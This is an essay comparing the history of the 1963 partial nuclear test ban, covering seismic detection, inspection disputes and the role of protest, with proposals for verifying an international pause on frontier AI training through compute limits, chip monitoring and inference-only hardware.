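In early 1959 Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US Air Force, proposed a way to cheat on a test ban. A bomb packed tightly into rock crushes and melts the rock around it, which sends out a strong seismic wave. If the bomb hangs in a large cavity instead, the hot gas spreads out before it presses on the walls. If the cavity is big enough, the walls flex and spring back without breaking, and the wave is much weaker. Latter and his colleagues calculated that a cavity could weaken the signal by a factor of 300.

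Seismologists later worked out formulas that show how much this matters. Ringdal, Marshall and Alewine (1992) derived one for the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. If *Y* is the yield in kilotons and *m* is the magnitude, measured from waves that pass through the Earth's interior, then

*m* = 4.45 + 0.75 × log₁₀ *Y*

For a bomb of 5 kilotons:

- Packed tightly in rock, it has a magnitude of 4.45 + 0.75 × 0.70, which is about 5.0.
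- In 1966 an American test in a salt cavity in Mississippi produced a signal about 70 times weaker than a tightly packed explosion would have. Magnitude is a logarithm of the signal's size, so a cavity like that lowers it by log₁₀ 70, or 1.85. The same bomb then has a magnitude of about 3.1.
- A tightly packed explosion of magnitude 3.1 would have a yield of only about 17 tons.

Earthquakes become roughly ten times as common with each one-point drop in magnitude. If a bomb's seismic magnitude falls by 1.85, there are therefore about 70 times as many earthquakes it could be mistaken for.

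Later American estimates imply that hiding a 5-kiloton test in salt would take a cavity about 85 metres across and more than 800 metres down. The tester would have to remove some 330,000 cubic metres of salt without arousing suspicion. No state is known to have hidden a test this way, but the possibility weakened the case for relying on distant seismographs. Hans Bethe, an American physicist who wanted a test ban, had to present the theory to the Soviet scientists in Geneva at the end of 1959. He later wrote that this embarrassed him because it implied that his government expected the Soviets to cheat on a massive scale.

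### Three inspections or seven

In February 1960 Eisenhower offered to limit the treaty's ban on underground tests to those above seismic magnitude 4.75, which American officials took to mean about 20 kilotons. By the 1992 formula, a Soviet test of only 2.5 kilotons would have reached that magnitude. The magnitudes of 1960 and 1992 are not exactly comparable, but Soviet tests were probably easier to detect than the negotiators believed, because the American estimates came from Nevada, where the rock weakens seismic waves more than it does in Kazakhstan.

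The Soviet Union accepted the idea of a threshold if all three powers also stopped smaller tests voluntarily. The two sides still had to agree how often foreign inspectors could visit the sites of unexplained events. Macmillan had suggested settling this with a fixed yearly quota.

| Date | Inspections a year on Soviet territory that the West wanted | Soviet offer |
|---|---|---|
| July 1960 | About 20 | 3 |
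| May 1961 | 12 to 20 | 3 |
| November 1961 | 12 to 20 | None |
| December 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
| February 1963 | 7 | 2 or 3 |

An invented example suggests that the difference between three and seven inspections a year matters. Suppose that 75 unexplained events occur in a year, that five of them are secret tests, and that inspectors choose sites at random. With three inspections, they have about a 19% chance of visiting at least one test site. With seven the chance is about 40%, and with 20 it is about 80%. Real inspectors would improve these odds by choosing the most suspicious events, but they would also have to find the exact spot and drill into it.

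Politics also shaped how many inspections each side would accept. Khrushchev regarded inspectors as spies, and he had something to hide, since the Soviet Union had far fewer long-range missiles in the early 1960s than Americans had feared. He also believed that American officials had told his diplomats three inspections would be enough, so the request for more looked to him like bad faith. Kennedy needed two-thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty, and many senators thought even seven inspections were too few. The negotiators were bargaining over the number of inspections before they had settled how large an area a team could search or who would fly it there.

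The treaty of August 1963 left out underground tests, which removed the need for inspections. It provides for no inspectors or control posts, and each government relies on its own planes, instruments and satellites. A state may test underground as long as the explosion doesn't spread radioactive debris beyond its borders.

This solution predated 1963. Eisenhower proposed a ban limited to the atmosphere in April 1959, and the United States and Britain presented a draft very like the final treaty in August 1962. Khrushchev rejected both. Dropping inspection made a treaty possible, but reaching one also required a change in Soviet policy.

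### What outsiders can see of a training run

A government that wants to detect a training run has to look for the equipment, because the run itself makes no flash and releases no debris. Chips are the best place to start. A single company manufactures most of the world's most advanced AI chips, and *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives this concentration as a key reason governments can detect and count them. The machines that print the chips come from one Dutch company, ASML, which depends on mirrors from one German company. Shipping each machine takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes, according to Mint.

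Chip sales also leave records. William Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, told Nautilus, in *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, that a business spending $10 million on computers will certainly tell the tax authorities, because otherwise it loses a large deduction. This is a good argument about businesses, but it hardly applies to a government that buys chips for a secret programme and pays no tax.

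Large data centres are visible to satellites and need enormous amounts of electricity, but an inspector can't tell from either fact whether the chips inside are training a new model or doing inference, which means running an existing model to answer users. Even precise power measurements don't settle what the chips are doing. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) studied an operator who tries to fool an auditor. In the worst case for the auditor, the power record was not enough to rule out hidden computation equal to 116% of the machine's declared capacity. When the auditor could also rerun the declared work under observation, among other favourable conditions, the figure fell to 5.9%.

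Even 5.9% is a lot in a large data centre. In one with 100,000 chips, it is equivalent to 5,900 chips. Nvidia's H100, which many developers used for training from 2023, can plausibly perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. At that rate, 5,900 chips could complete a training run of 10²⁵ operations, the threshold in the Sanders–Casar bill, in about seven weeks.

Auditors could instead check the calculation itself. During a run, the developer would publish short digital fingerprints of its intermediate results, which reveal nothing about the model but would expose any later change to those results. The auditor would then pick a few steps at random and repeat them on trusted hardware. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes a system of this kind for fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model, which added between 11% and 36% to the cost of training. Those figures come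 from models far smaller than frontier models. Different chips can also give slightly different results for the same calculation, and engineers still need a way to tell these differences from fraud.

Algorithms are much harder to observe than chips, because a researcher can carry a better training method across a border in her head. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers having inspectors review training runs for new methods, but they could do this only on chips they already monitor. They couldn't rule out a secret data centre developing and using better methods.

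### Two lines and sixteen chips

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, set out the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's plan for a halt. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states and jointly enforce two limits on training:

- Training runs above 10²⁴ operations would be illegal.
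- Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval, and inspectors would monitor them.
- Smaller runs would need no permission.

The upper limit is a tenth of the Sanders–Casar threshold and would have prohibited DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025 that took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Companies could still run models they had already trained.

The coalition would have to track new chips from the factory and find existing ones through sales records, intelligence agencies, whistleblowers and surprise inspections. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored buildings. At first, inspectors would have continuous physical access to the chips in those buildings.

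Simple arithmetic shows what these limits would do. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second per chip:

- 10,000 chips perform 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. They complete 10²⁵ operations in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days, and 10²⁴ in about three days.
- 16 chips perform 6.4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. They need about five years for 10²⁴ operations, but only 18 days for 10²².

The 16-chip limit therefore helps enforce the upper threshold well but the lower one poorly. Someone with a legal, unmonitored cluster could exceed 10²² operations in under three weeks without asking for approval, and inspectors would be unlikely to notice.

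Scher and colleagues also want to restrict research, because better algorithms can make up for less compute. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this work, so governments could interview them and protect those who report violations. The 1958 moratorium had no such restriction. Under the draft agreement, the chips would still exist, so a country could openly quit and begin a large training run at once. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this and note that if states destroyed the chips and the factories, rebuilding them might take a decade or more. They chose not to require this so that people could keep using existing AI.

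### How a compute limit wears away

Developers keep finding ways to train an equally capable model with less compute. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, the number falls to a tenth in about 2.1 years (log 10 ÷ log 3), so a capability that takes 10²⁵ operations today would fit under the 10²⁴ limit about two years from now.

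| Years from now | Operations needed for the same capability | Chips needed to finish in 29 days |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁵ | 10,000 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | About 3,300 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | About 1,100 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²³ | About 120 |
| 6 | 1.4 × 10²² | About 14 |

After six years, the run fits inside a cluster that the Institute's plan would leave unmonitored. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion without giving a date. As the facility needed for a given capability shrinks, governments can still stop violations in facilities they control, but finding hidden ones becomes intractable.

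The threefold figure comes from years when thousands of researchers were free to experiment. A halt would probably slow them, since they test new methods by training models. But progress also comes in unpredictable jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the compute requirement about sevenfold, equal to roughly two years of progress.

Nuclear verification got easier with time. The dispute over Rainier and the later Nevada tests led the American government to spend heavily on seismology, and scientists became able to identify smaller and smaller explosions. The size of a one-kiloton explosion did not change as detection improved. The tools for inspecting AI development may improve too, but training a system of a given capability takes less and less computing, so inspectors would have to find smaller and smaller training runs.

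More or better hardware can reduce the time available to detect cheating. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a pause in which two powers stop advancing their models but keep adding compute. This doesn't break the agreement, but it means either power could surpass the paused models sooner if it began a secret project. The paper tests this on Plan A, a proposal by the forecasting group AI Futures Project for the United States and China to pause from 2035 to 2040. In such a pause, there may be less time to detect cheating in the last year than in the first.

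One answer is to limit capability directly. On 22 November, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki proposed that companies agree not to cross common limits based on perplexity and other measurements until researchers can better understand and monitor AI, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options, so a lower number means a better model. Improved algorithms wouldn't weaken a limit on perplexity, because it applies to how well the model performs rather than the resources used to build it.

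A limit on perplexity would be harder to verify than a limit on chips, because outsiders can count chips without seeing a model but need access to the model to measure its perplexity. A company could withhold its best model. Perplexity also depends on which text the testers choose. Pachocki did not say what the first limit should be or when it would start.

### Chips that cannot train

In early October 2026 more than two dozen researchers at Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions published a working paper on what they call a "hardwired pause". Factories would switch from making chips that can train frontier models to making inference-only chips. People could keep using existing models while the world's capacity to train new ones gradually disappeared. Three of the researchers, Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday, argue in *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*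 that such a pause could last a decade or more, depending on how fast training becomes more efficient.

The plan shifts much of the checking from the data centre to the chip factory. This is sensible for much the same reason that it made sense to ban nuclear tests only in places where nobody could hide one. Inspectors struggle to tell what a chip is calculating, but advanced factories are few and impossible to conceal. The plan also deals with part of the problem raised in *Agreements Have a Clock*, because the compute that countries add during the pause would be unsuitable for training.

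Chips of roughly this kind exist. The Toronto company Taalas sells a card with one small Meta model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) built permanently into the silicon. According to *Hardwired*, a newsletter article about the company, the card produces about 17,000 tokens, or pieces of words, per second for each user. That would be roughly 74 times as fast as an Nvidia H200, but the figures are Taalas's own. Such chips sell poorly when the model they contain is out of date within months. Eichengreen and his co-authors point out in Mint that a pause would remove this drawback, since no better model would arrive.

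Chips that run a variety of approved models are a bigger problem. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates inference-only chips as moderately feasible and one to four years away. It warns that users could probably convert some existing inference chips to training without much effort, as one engineer did with an Amazon chip. Designers would have to deliberately make the new chips bad at training, and governments with large budgets would then try to get around the design.

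The chips already in data centres are the other gap. The hardwired pause would phase them out, but until replacements arrived, inspectors would have to make sure that owners used them only for inference. That requires a census of the existing stock and a way to monitor it, the same two things the Institute's plan needs. A post on the Alignment Forum, *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training*, sets out what would make its author confident that monitoring could substantially slow covert training. Any one of three measures might be enough:

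- Proof that declared work accounts for more than 95% of the chips' computation or memory.
- Wiping the chips' memory every few minutes, so that no long training run can build up.
- Recomputing the chips' outputs closely enough to cut the room for hidden messages below 0.01%.

The author knew of nobody who had built a prototype that met any of these standards.

Inference-only chips also wouldn't stop AI systems from doing research. Wesley Holliday, the philosopher among the three, told Nautilus that existing models couldn't train their successors on such chips. But a model could still use them to look for better training algorithms, and a state with a secret stock of old chips could then try those algorithms. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* adds that inference needs relatively few chips, so inspectors would have to monitor almost every relevant cluster to rule this out.

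### Is cheating undetectable?

Eichengreen and colleagues argue that to go significantly beyond today's frontier models in secret, a cheat would need hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years, and would have to convince the world throughout that the chips were doing something else. Critics of a pause often say that nobody could detect cheating, because AI is software and anyone with computers can work on it in secret. Eichengreen and colleagues concede that it may be impossible to catch somebody who trains a small model on one computer, but they argue that small models are not the danger.

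Fithian estimates that OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 chips over four to six months. At the rate assumed above, five months on 100,000 chips would be about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, or roughly 500 times the Institute's upper limit. He also says that all of China has less hardware than OpenAI. If so, a secret Chinese programme to overtake Astra would need a large part of the country's AI chips. Diverting them would be hard to hide from American intelligence and from the Chinese companies that lost them.

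The objection gets stronger as a pause goes on. If the compute requirement kept falling threefold a year, then after about eight years 16 chips could train a model equal to Astra in five months. About two years later, they could train a model that would take ten times Astra's compute today. The pause would then have lasted about a decade, as long as its proponents hope for, but they can't count on much more unless the research slows too. Critics who call cheating undetectable are mostly wrong about a pause of one or two years, but they could well be right about a halt of several decades, which the Institute thinks may be necessary.

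Eichengreen and his co-authors also argue that verification doesn't have to be perfect, because a government that cheats risks losing the benefits of continued cooperation. The argument is sound if governments are patient, but the authors doubt that American and Chinese leaders are. It is less convincing for AI than for nuclear tests. In 1963 one undetected underground test would have taught the Soviet Union something useful about one design. If the people who fear superintelligence are right, one successful secret project could decide the contest, and the winner would have no reason to care about future cooperation.

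The greatest difficulty may be access. The 1963 treaty works without foreign inspectors, but none of these plans could. Scher and colleagues say that verification requires physical access to the chips. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes placing American and Chinese inspectors inside frontier AI companies, with permission to read internal messages, code and records of compute use. The inspectors could probably detect more than any instrument, including forbidden research, but they could also learn most of a company's secrets. By comparison, Khrushchev refused to accept more than three short visits a year to the sites of seismic events.

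A domestic scheme would avoid the fear of foreign spies. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) suggests that AI companies regularly disclose how they divide their compute among serving customers, safety research and making models more capable, and that an independent auditor check the figures. Larsen and Dean estimate very roughly that limiting the share spent on making models more capable to 15% from January 2027 would delay runaway AI progress by a year. Domestic audits could also test the methods that an international agreement would later need.

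*The Closing Window* (2026) describes a last resort for rival governments that don't trust any method of monitoring. They could switch off or disconnect their AI chips and let each other's inspectors confirm that the hardware has no power. This is much easier to check than what a running chip is calculating, but it would also end the services that people and businesses get from existing models. The negotiators of 1963 made their ban checkable by narrowing it, but governments that couldn't tell training from inference would have to widen theirs to cover both, which would be far more disruptive.

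## Did the protests bring about the 1963 treaty?

In 1959, 1961 and 1962, Khrushchev rejected a ban limited to above-ground tests, but he accepted one in July 1963. By then, people had been protesting against the tests for nine years. The protesters deserve different amounts of credit for the opening of talks, the Soviet change of mind and the Senate's approval, because these had different causes.

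### From Cuba to Moscow

In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. Kennedy ordered a naval blockade, and Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles after a week in which both men thought nuclear war possible. Norman Cousins of SANE spent that week in Massachusetts at a meeting of private American and Soviet citizens, part of a series he had started at Eisenhower's request. He recalled that the group passed messages between Khrushchev, Kennedy and Pope John XXIII (*War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Norman Cousins, 1986*, American Archive of Public Broadcasting).

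The Pope then asked Cousins to go to Moscow and seek the release of a Ukrainian archbishop. Kennedy asked him to use the same trip to tell Khrushchev that the United States wanted peaceful relations and a test ban. Wittner's *Looking Back*, an article on Cousins's part in the treaty, says that Cousins and Khrushchev talked for more than three hours that December. Khrushchev said he would meet Kennedy "more than halfway", and five days later he sent Kennedy a long letter about a ban.

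The quarrel over the number of inspections nearly ended the effort. Cousins told Secretary of State Dean Rusk that a Soviet official named Zhukov had said Khrushchev needed "some results for his policy" of seeking agreement with the West, and that without them Soviet policy would have to change. Zhukov also said that the Soviet leaders felt "hoodwinked" when Kennedy rejected three inspections. Rusk recorded this account in a note published as the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation*.

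Kennedy sent Cousins back in April 1963. By his own account, Cousins had failed and was about to leave Khrushchev's house on the Black Sea when Khrushchev told him to sit down, agreed to start again and said the next move was Kennedy's. Cousins is the main source for his own success, but other evidence shows that both governments took him seriously. The National Security Archive's *Transcript of Conversation*, from a White House recording of 5 April, begins with Robert Kennedy, the attorney general, reporting what he and the Soviet ambassador had said about Cousins's request to see Khrushchev.

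Back in Washington, Cousins urged Kennedy to make a dramatic speech about peace and wrote a draft, which Kennedy's speechwriter drew on. Kennedy gave the speech at American University on 10 June. He called for a fresh start on the test ban, said the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other states did not, and announced that negotiators would soon meet in Moscow.

The three governments had already agreed to hold the Moscow talks when Kennedy announced them in this speech, so Wittner overstates its effect by calling it the catalyst for the treaty. The speech did improve the mood. Khrushchev called it the best by any American president since Roosevelt, and Cousins noted that the Soviet authorities broadcast and printed it after a few days' delay.

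On 2 July Khrushchev said publicly that he would accept a ban that left out underground tests. W. Averell Harriman, Kennedy's negotiator, arrived in Moscow two weeks later. Carl Kaysen, a White House adviser who went with him, told WGBH, the Boston broadcaster, that Kennedy's instructions were in effect to get a treaty and not haggle over numbers. The Americans still hoped to discuss a complete ban and had brought a seismologist, Frank Press, who telephoned every Soviet colleague he knew. All of them were out of town or unavailable. Press concluded that the Soviets did not intend to discuss underground tests, and he flew home within two days. The negotiators initialled the partial treaty on 25 July.

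### Winning the Senate

The treaty needed the votes of two-thirds of the senators present. Edward Teller, a physicist who had helped develop the hydrogen bomb, travelled the country and appeared on television to argue against the treaty. *Test-Ban Pact Has Cautious Support Of 73% of Americans, Poll Shows* (Harris, 1963) had found broad support before the Moscow talks opened, and the Democratic Party reprinted the poll. But Cousins recalled that letters to Congress had at one point run 15 to 1 against a test ban. Most people mildly favoured a ban but stayed silent, while opponents wrote to their senators.

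Kennedy set up the Citizens Committee for a Nuclear Test Ban to change this, with Cousins as its chief organiser. On 7 August, Kennedy thanked its members for trying to sway public opinion, and they discussed plans for an advertising campaign (Miller Center, *Meetings*, 1963). Officials were working on the same problem. Smith (1963), in *Summary Record of NSC Standing Group Meeting No. 11, July 30*, noted a proposal to counter the attention given to Teller's doubts by polling Nobel Prize winners, most of whom would presumably support the treaty. According to Cousins, the letters to Congress eventually became almost evenly divided.

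The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed forces, mattered at least as much. They had argued in April that the United States needed to test "in all environments" to stay ahead. If they had testified against the treaty, it would almost certainly have failed. The Office of the Historian's *August 1963* lists their statement of 12 August, which expressed concerns but supported ratification. By then the White House had accepted their conditions, which included further underground testing and better monitoring of other countries.

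Senator J. William Fulbright, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, reassured colleagues that the treaty would not affect the use of nuclear weapons in war. He said in the debate reprinted in *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* that it was "not a ban-the-bomb treaty". On 24 September the Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19, which was 14 more votes than the required two-thirds, although Cousins later said that the treaty "just squeaked through".

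This campaign is evidence that a movement can help a government that already agrees with it, but poor evidence that protesters can force a government to act against its wishes. The president wanted the treaty, and he recruited a leader of the protest movement to help him get it past the Senate. The movement was useful to him because SANE and its allies had spent six years finding people who would write letters.

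### One offer, made four times

The Western governments had offered a partial ban well before 1963, so the date of the treaty depended mostly on when the Soviet Union would accept.

| Date | Western offer | Soviet answer | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 1959 | No tests in the atmosphere up to a height of 50 km | Rejected; the Soviet Union wanted a comprehensive ban | All three powers were observing the moratorium |
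| September 1961 | No tests in the atmosphere | Rejected | Crisis over Berlin; the Soviet Union had just resumed testing |
| August 1962 | No tests except underground | Rejected | A new Soviet test series had begun |
| July 1963 | No tests except underground | Accepted | Nine months after the Cuban crisis; open quarrel with China |

American and British protest can hardly explain why Khrushchev's fourth answer differed from his third. The protesters had no direct influence over him, and their own governments were already offering what he eventually signed. But protest may explain why those governments kept making the offer.

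### What the protesters can claim

Wittner has made the fullest case that public pressure helped bring about the treaty, in a three-volume history of the movement against nuclear weapons. In a talk summarised by the Wilson Center, he credited activism and public opinion with the moratorium of 1958 and Kennedy's signing of the treaty.

His case is strongest for the 1950s. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) collects records of private meetings at which American leaders worried about what others thought of the tests. In May 1954 Eisenhower said that everybody seemed to think Americans were "skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers" and suggested that a moratorium might help. Four years later his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, asked whether better weapons were worth "the moral isolation of the United States". Dulles feared losing Japan, West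 Germany and Britain as allies.

The same pressure made it hard for the United States to leave the talks once they had begun. In January 1959 John McCone of the Atomic Energy Commission proposed banning only tests in the atmosphere. Dulles thought this politically impossible. Even if there was only one chance in a hundred that the Soviet Union would accept a complete ban, he said, dropping the proposal for one would let Moscow walk out and leave the United States with all the blame. For a few months, public opinion therefore also stopped the United States from offering the kind of ban that the parties signed in 1963.

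Two books support the view that protest helped to start the talks. In *Blowing on the Wind* (1978), Robert Divine shows how the American argument over fallout from 1954 to 1960 turned a technical programme into a political problem. In *Domestic Society and International Cooperation* (1998), Jeffrey Knopf finds that activists influenced American presidents' decisions to seek arms talks. Neither book is mainly about why the Soviet Union agreed to the treaty in 1963.

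The evidence for the Kennedy years is mostly recollection. According to *The Power of Women Strike for Peace* (Robinson, 2021), Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, later gave the credit for persuading the president to Women Strike for Peace, SANE and Linus Pauling, not to "the arms controllers inside government". New Politics' *An Intellectual Activist* reports that Wittner, who had picketed the White House in 1961 and thought it pointless, later found an interview with Adrian Fisher, a senior arms control official. Fisher recalled that public pressure, including the pickets, had made the administration delay its return to testing.

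Officials rarely credit protesters, as Meyer notes, so Wiesner and Fisher are more believable than most. Still, Wiesner was speaking in about 1970, when scientists had good reason to want to side with the protesters, and Fisher described a delay in testing rather than a treaty.

### Fear, China and the scientists

Khrushchev told Cousins that he had nightmares about how close the Cuban crisis had come to war. Cousins called the crisis a watershed for both leaders, and it came between the third and fourth offers. But Khrushchev kept rejecting a partial ban until late spring 1963. Fear of war gave him a reason to want some agreement with Kennedy, but a non-aggression pact, which he also asked for, would have served that purpose too.

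Both governments also wanted to keep other countries from getting the bomb. Kennedy told reporters in March 1963 that 15, 20 or 25 nations might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and he worried about China most of all. American officials had guessed in 1958 that Soviet leaders saw a test ban as a way to hold back new nuclear states and resist Chinese requests for weapons while giving up little. Soviet leaders also feared that West Germany would get the bomb.

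A partial ban could do little to stop more states from developing a bomb, since they could still test underground. Kennedy's advisers knew this but thought the treaty "worth a try". A senior CIA official had predicted in October 1962 that China would go ahead whatever Moscow did, and China exploded its first bomb two years later.

The treaty was much more useful for embarrassing China than for disarming it. While Harriman was negotiating in Moscow, a Chinese delegation under Deng Xiaoping was also there, attacking Soviet policy. Harriman believed that Khrushchev wanted to isolate the Chinese as "the only nation refusing to cooperate on this highly emotional subject". Of all the explanations, the quarrel with China best fits the treaty's timing. It had been growing for years, and when it reached a crisis in the summer of 1963, Khrushchev had less reason to avoid offending Beijing and more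 reason to show that his approach to the West was working.

Harriman's phrase also suggests how protest could have affected Soviet policy indirectly. Campaigners in Japan, Europe, America and the non-aligned countries had made testing a "highly emotional subject". If nobody had cared about fallout, Khrushchev would have gained little by signing a treaty that China could reject without losing much.

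Benjamin Greene's *Eisenhower, Science Advice, and the Nuclear Test-Ban Debate, 1945–1963* (2007) emphasises the role of the president's scientific advisers. For most of his first five years in office, Eisenhower got his technical advice on testing from people who wanted it to continue, above all Teller and Lewis Strauss, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission. After the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in October 1957, he brought a new group of scientists into the White House, some of whom told him things the weapons laboratories had not. In March 1958 a panel led by Hans Bethe reported that inspectors could check a ban well enough, and that by the end of the year the United States should be ahead in nearly every weight class of weapon, so a halt would preserve its lead. That August Eisenhower told Strauss that the Commission's position "offered no prospect except an arms race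 into the indefinite future".

This explains why Eisenhower acted in 1958, when protest had been growing for some time. He had wanted to improve his country's image since 1954, and now he had experts who could tell the Pentagon that a halt was safe. But scientists inside the government also seriously harmed the test ban. The pessimistic American reassessment of underground tests in January 1959 rested partly on an Air Force estimate that greatly overstated how many small earthquakes occur in the Soviet Union. Because the work was secret, nobody discovered the mistake for several years.

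Soviet scientists also had some influence. Matthew Evangelista, in *Unarmed Forces* (1999), traces how they learned ideas about arms control from Western colleagues at unofficial conferences and took them to their own leaders. Andrei Sakharov, who designed Soviet hydrogen bombs, wrote in his memoirs that a colleague suggested reviving the partial ban in 1962, and that he took the idea to the minister in charge of nuclear weapons. Soviet scientists had few ways to reach the leadership, but a leader they convinced could change policy without winning over a parliament. If Sakharov's memory is right, the idea reached the leadership well before Khrushchev acted on it, so something else must have determined when he acted.

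On this evidence, protest did much to bring about the 1958 talks and to keep a partial ban on offer, and it supplied the Senate campaign's volunteers. The missile crisis and the break with China better explain why Khrushchev accepted the ban. If the tests had never become a public issue, he might have found another way to improve relations with Washington, and in that case both powers would probably have kept testing in the atmosphere for longer.

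### How a campaign reaches a government

The first attempt to stop testing through an election went badly. In April 1956 Adlai Stevenson, who became the Democratic candidate for president, proposed that the United States stop testing hydrogen bombs. Cousins helped persuade him to make this a main theme of his autumn campaign. Vice President Nixon called the idea "catastrophic nonsense". Less than three weeks before the vote, the Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, wrote to Eisenhower in support of a test ban and referred approvingly to "certain prominent public figures" in America, which made Stevenson seem to have Moscow's endorsement. Stevenson lost to Eisenhower by 15 percentage points, though he would probably have lost to such a popular president anyway.

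Eisenhower had been attracted to a moratorium for two years, and Stevenson's 1956 campaign made it harder for him to say so. Even in August 1958, Strauss regarded the decision to stop testing as a triumph for the Russians and the Democrats. But the campaign was also the first time millions of Americans heard a serious candidate argue for a halt, and Eisenhower adopted one within two years. Kennedy kept the 1963 treaty from being seen as a Democratic cause by treating it as a matter for both parties and courting doubtful Republicans.

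*Peace Movements and Policy* (Cortright 2024) gives a more hopeful example of the electoral route. More than 10 million people marched against the invasion of Iraq in February 2003 and failed to stop it. Many of them then turned to elections and lobbying, and helped to elect a Democratic Congress in 2006 and Barack Obama in 2008. The troops left in 2011. Cortright was a leader of that movement and has an interest in its success, and the war's failures would have hurt the Republicans even without the marches. But he is right that a campaign can fail to win its first demand and still affect who makes the next decision.

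A go-between like Cousins can achieve something much faster, though it is hard to know how much credit his movement deserves. Wittner argues that leading a mass movement increased Cousins's influence. Cousins himself said he went to Moscow because of his contacts from the citizens' meetings and his work for the Pope during the missile crisis. A magazine editor with the same contacts and no connection to SANE might have received the same invitation, but he would have had less reason to use his time with Khrushchev to discuss a test ban, and he couldn't have organised the Citizens Committee afterwards.

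Allied governments can carry pressure across borders. Macmillan pushed both Eisenhower and Kennedy to compromise, and Bethe thought Britain would accept much weaker controls than the United States would. British governments had quietly resisted a ban until Britain had tested its own hydrogen bombs and could expect American help with its weapons. In August 1958 Eisenhower agreed to share weapon design information with Britain, partly to make sure it would join the moratorium.

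Members of Women Strike for Peace constantly visited Congress and government offices, and in 1962 the group sent 50 women to the disarmament conference in Geneva. Robinson describes how the group also survived accusations of harbouring communists, which had damaged older groups. SANE had lost much of its reputation this way, so the women kept no membership lists that investigators could seize. When the House Un-American Activities Committee summoned 14 of their leaders in December 1962, supporters filled the room with children and handed roses to the witnesses. The first witness told the congressmen that mothers saw strontium-90 on the breakfast table. The hearing made the committee look foolish, and afterwards it was difficult to dismiss concern about fallout as Soviet propaganda.

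### Has activism moved AI policy?

Charlie Harrison, who has taken part in AI protests, looked for historical evidence that protest can restrain a technology. In *Efficacy of AI activism*, a 2023 forum post, he compared AI with earlier technologies by who was driving their development and why people wanted to stop them. He then estimated how much protest had raised the chance of each outcome. If an outcome had a 50% chance without protest and a 70% chance with it, protest contributed 20 percentage points. His first version treated the outcome as certain once people had protested, which would make the contribution 50 points in this example. He corrected this after a reader objected.

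| Outcome | Contribution of protest, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Stricter British climate targets, 2019 | 40–70 |
| Harvard drops a test flight in Sweden for research on dimming sunlight | 30–60 |
| Europe stops approving new genetically modified crops, late 1990s | 30–50 |
| President Reagan turns towards arms control, 1980s | 20–40 |
| Later treaties between the superpowers | 5–15 |
| A British experiment on dimming sunlight is cancelled, 2012 | 10–30 |
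| Germany phases out nuclear power, 2011–2023 | 10–30 |
| National bans on CFCs, late 1970s | 5–25 |
| Stricter international rules on CFCs, from 1990 | 1–10 |
| Kazakhstan gives up its nuclear weapons, 1990s | 5–15 |
| Sweden abandons its nuclear weapons programme, 1960s | 1–15 |

These are Harrison's own judgements after two to five hours of reading on each case, and he asked experts to correct him. The list doesn't show how often protest works, because it contains only cases where protesters got what they wanted. It doesn't include the 1963 treaty. The closest case is Kazakhstan, where a movement led by a poet forced the Soviet authorities to cancel 11 of the 18 nuclear tests planned for 1989. The test site closed two years later.

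If his estimates are roughly right, protest affects national decisions more than international ones. He credits it with up to 25 points for national bans on CFCs and at most 10 for the international rules, and his estimates for Reagan's change of attitude and the treaties that followed show a similar gap. The history of the test ban fits this pattern, since protest affected Washington much more than Moscow. This is discouraging for campaigners who want a treaty between the United States and China.

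The main published objection is that AI companies can spend far more on lobbying than the industries in these cases. Harrison replied that the German government closed the country's nuclear reactors even though a 2010 law extending their lives had been worth about €73 billion in extra profits to their owners. His critic then cited the $957 million spent on American technology lobbying in 2023, only part of which concerned AI. Harrison's German example is a good one, but he also relied on AI companies being small compared with oil companies, and valued OpenAI at about $30 billion. Investors have since put hundreds of billions of dollars into AI, so the objection is now stronger.

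Harrison thought AI protests were more likely to raise awareness than to bring about a pause, partly because a pause had so few powerful political allies. A pause has more such allies in late 2026, and activism has influenced what they write, since Sanders's data-centre bill cites the 2023 open letter. But neither of his bills has become law, and the local votes against data centres in November were mainly about electricity costs and noise.

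The companies' own pauses are even weaker evidence that protest works. OpenAI's pauses came when they did because of security failures, and neither of the two reasons Amodei gave for slowing down involved protest. Protest may have influenced him anyway, since executives are no more likely than presidents to credit protesters, but the sequence of events can be explained without it.

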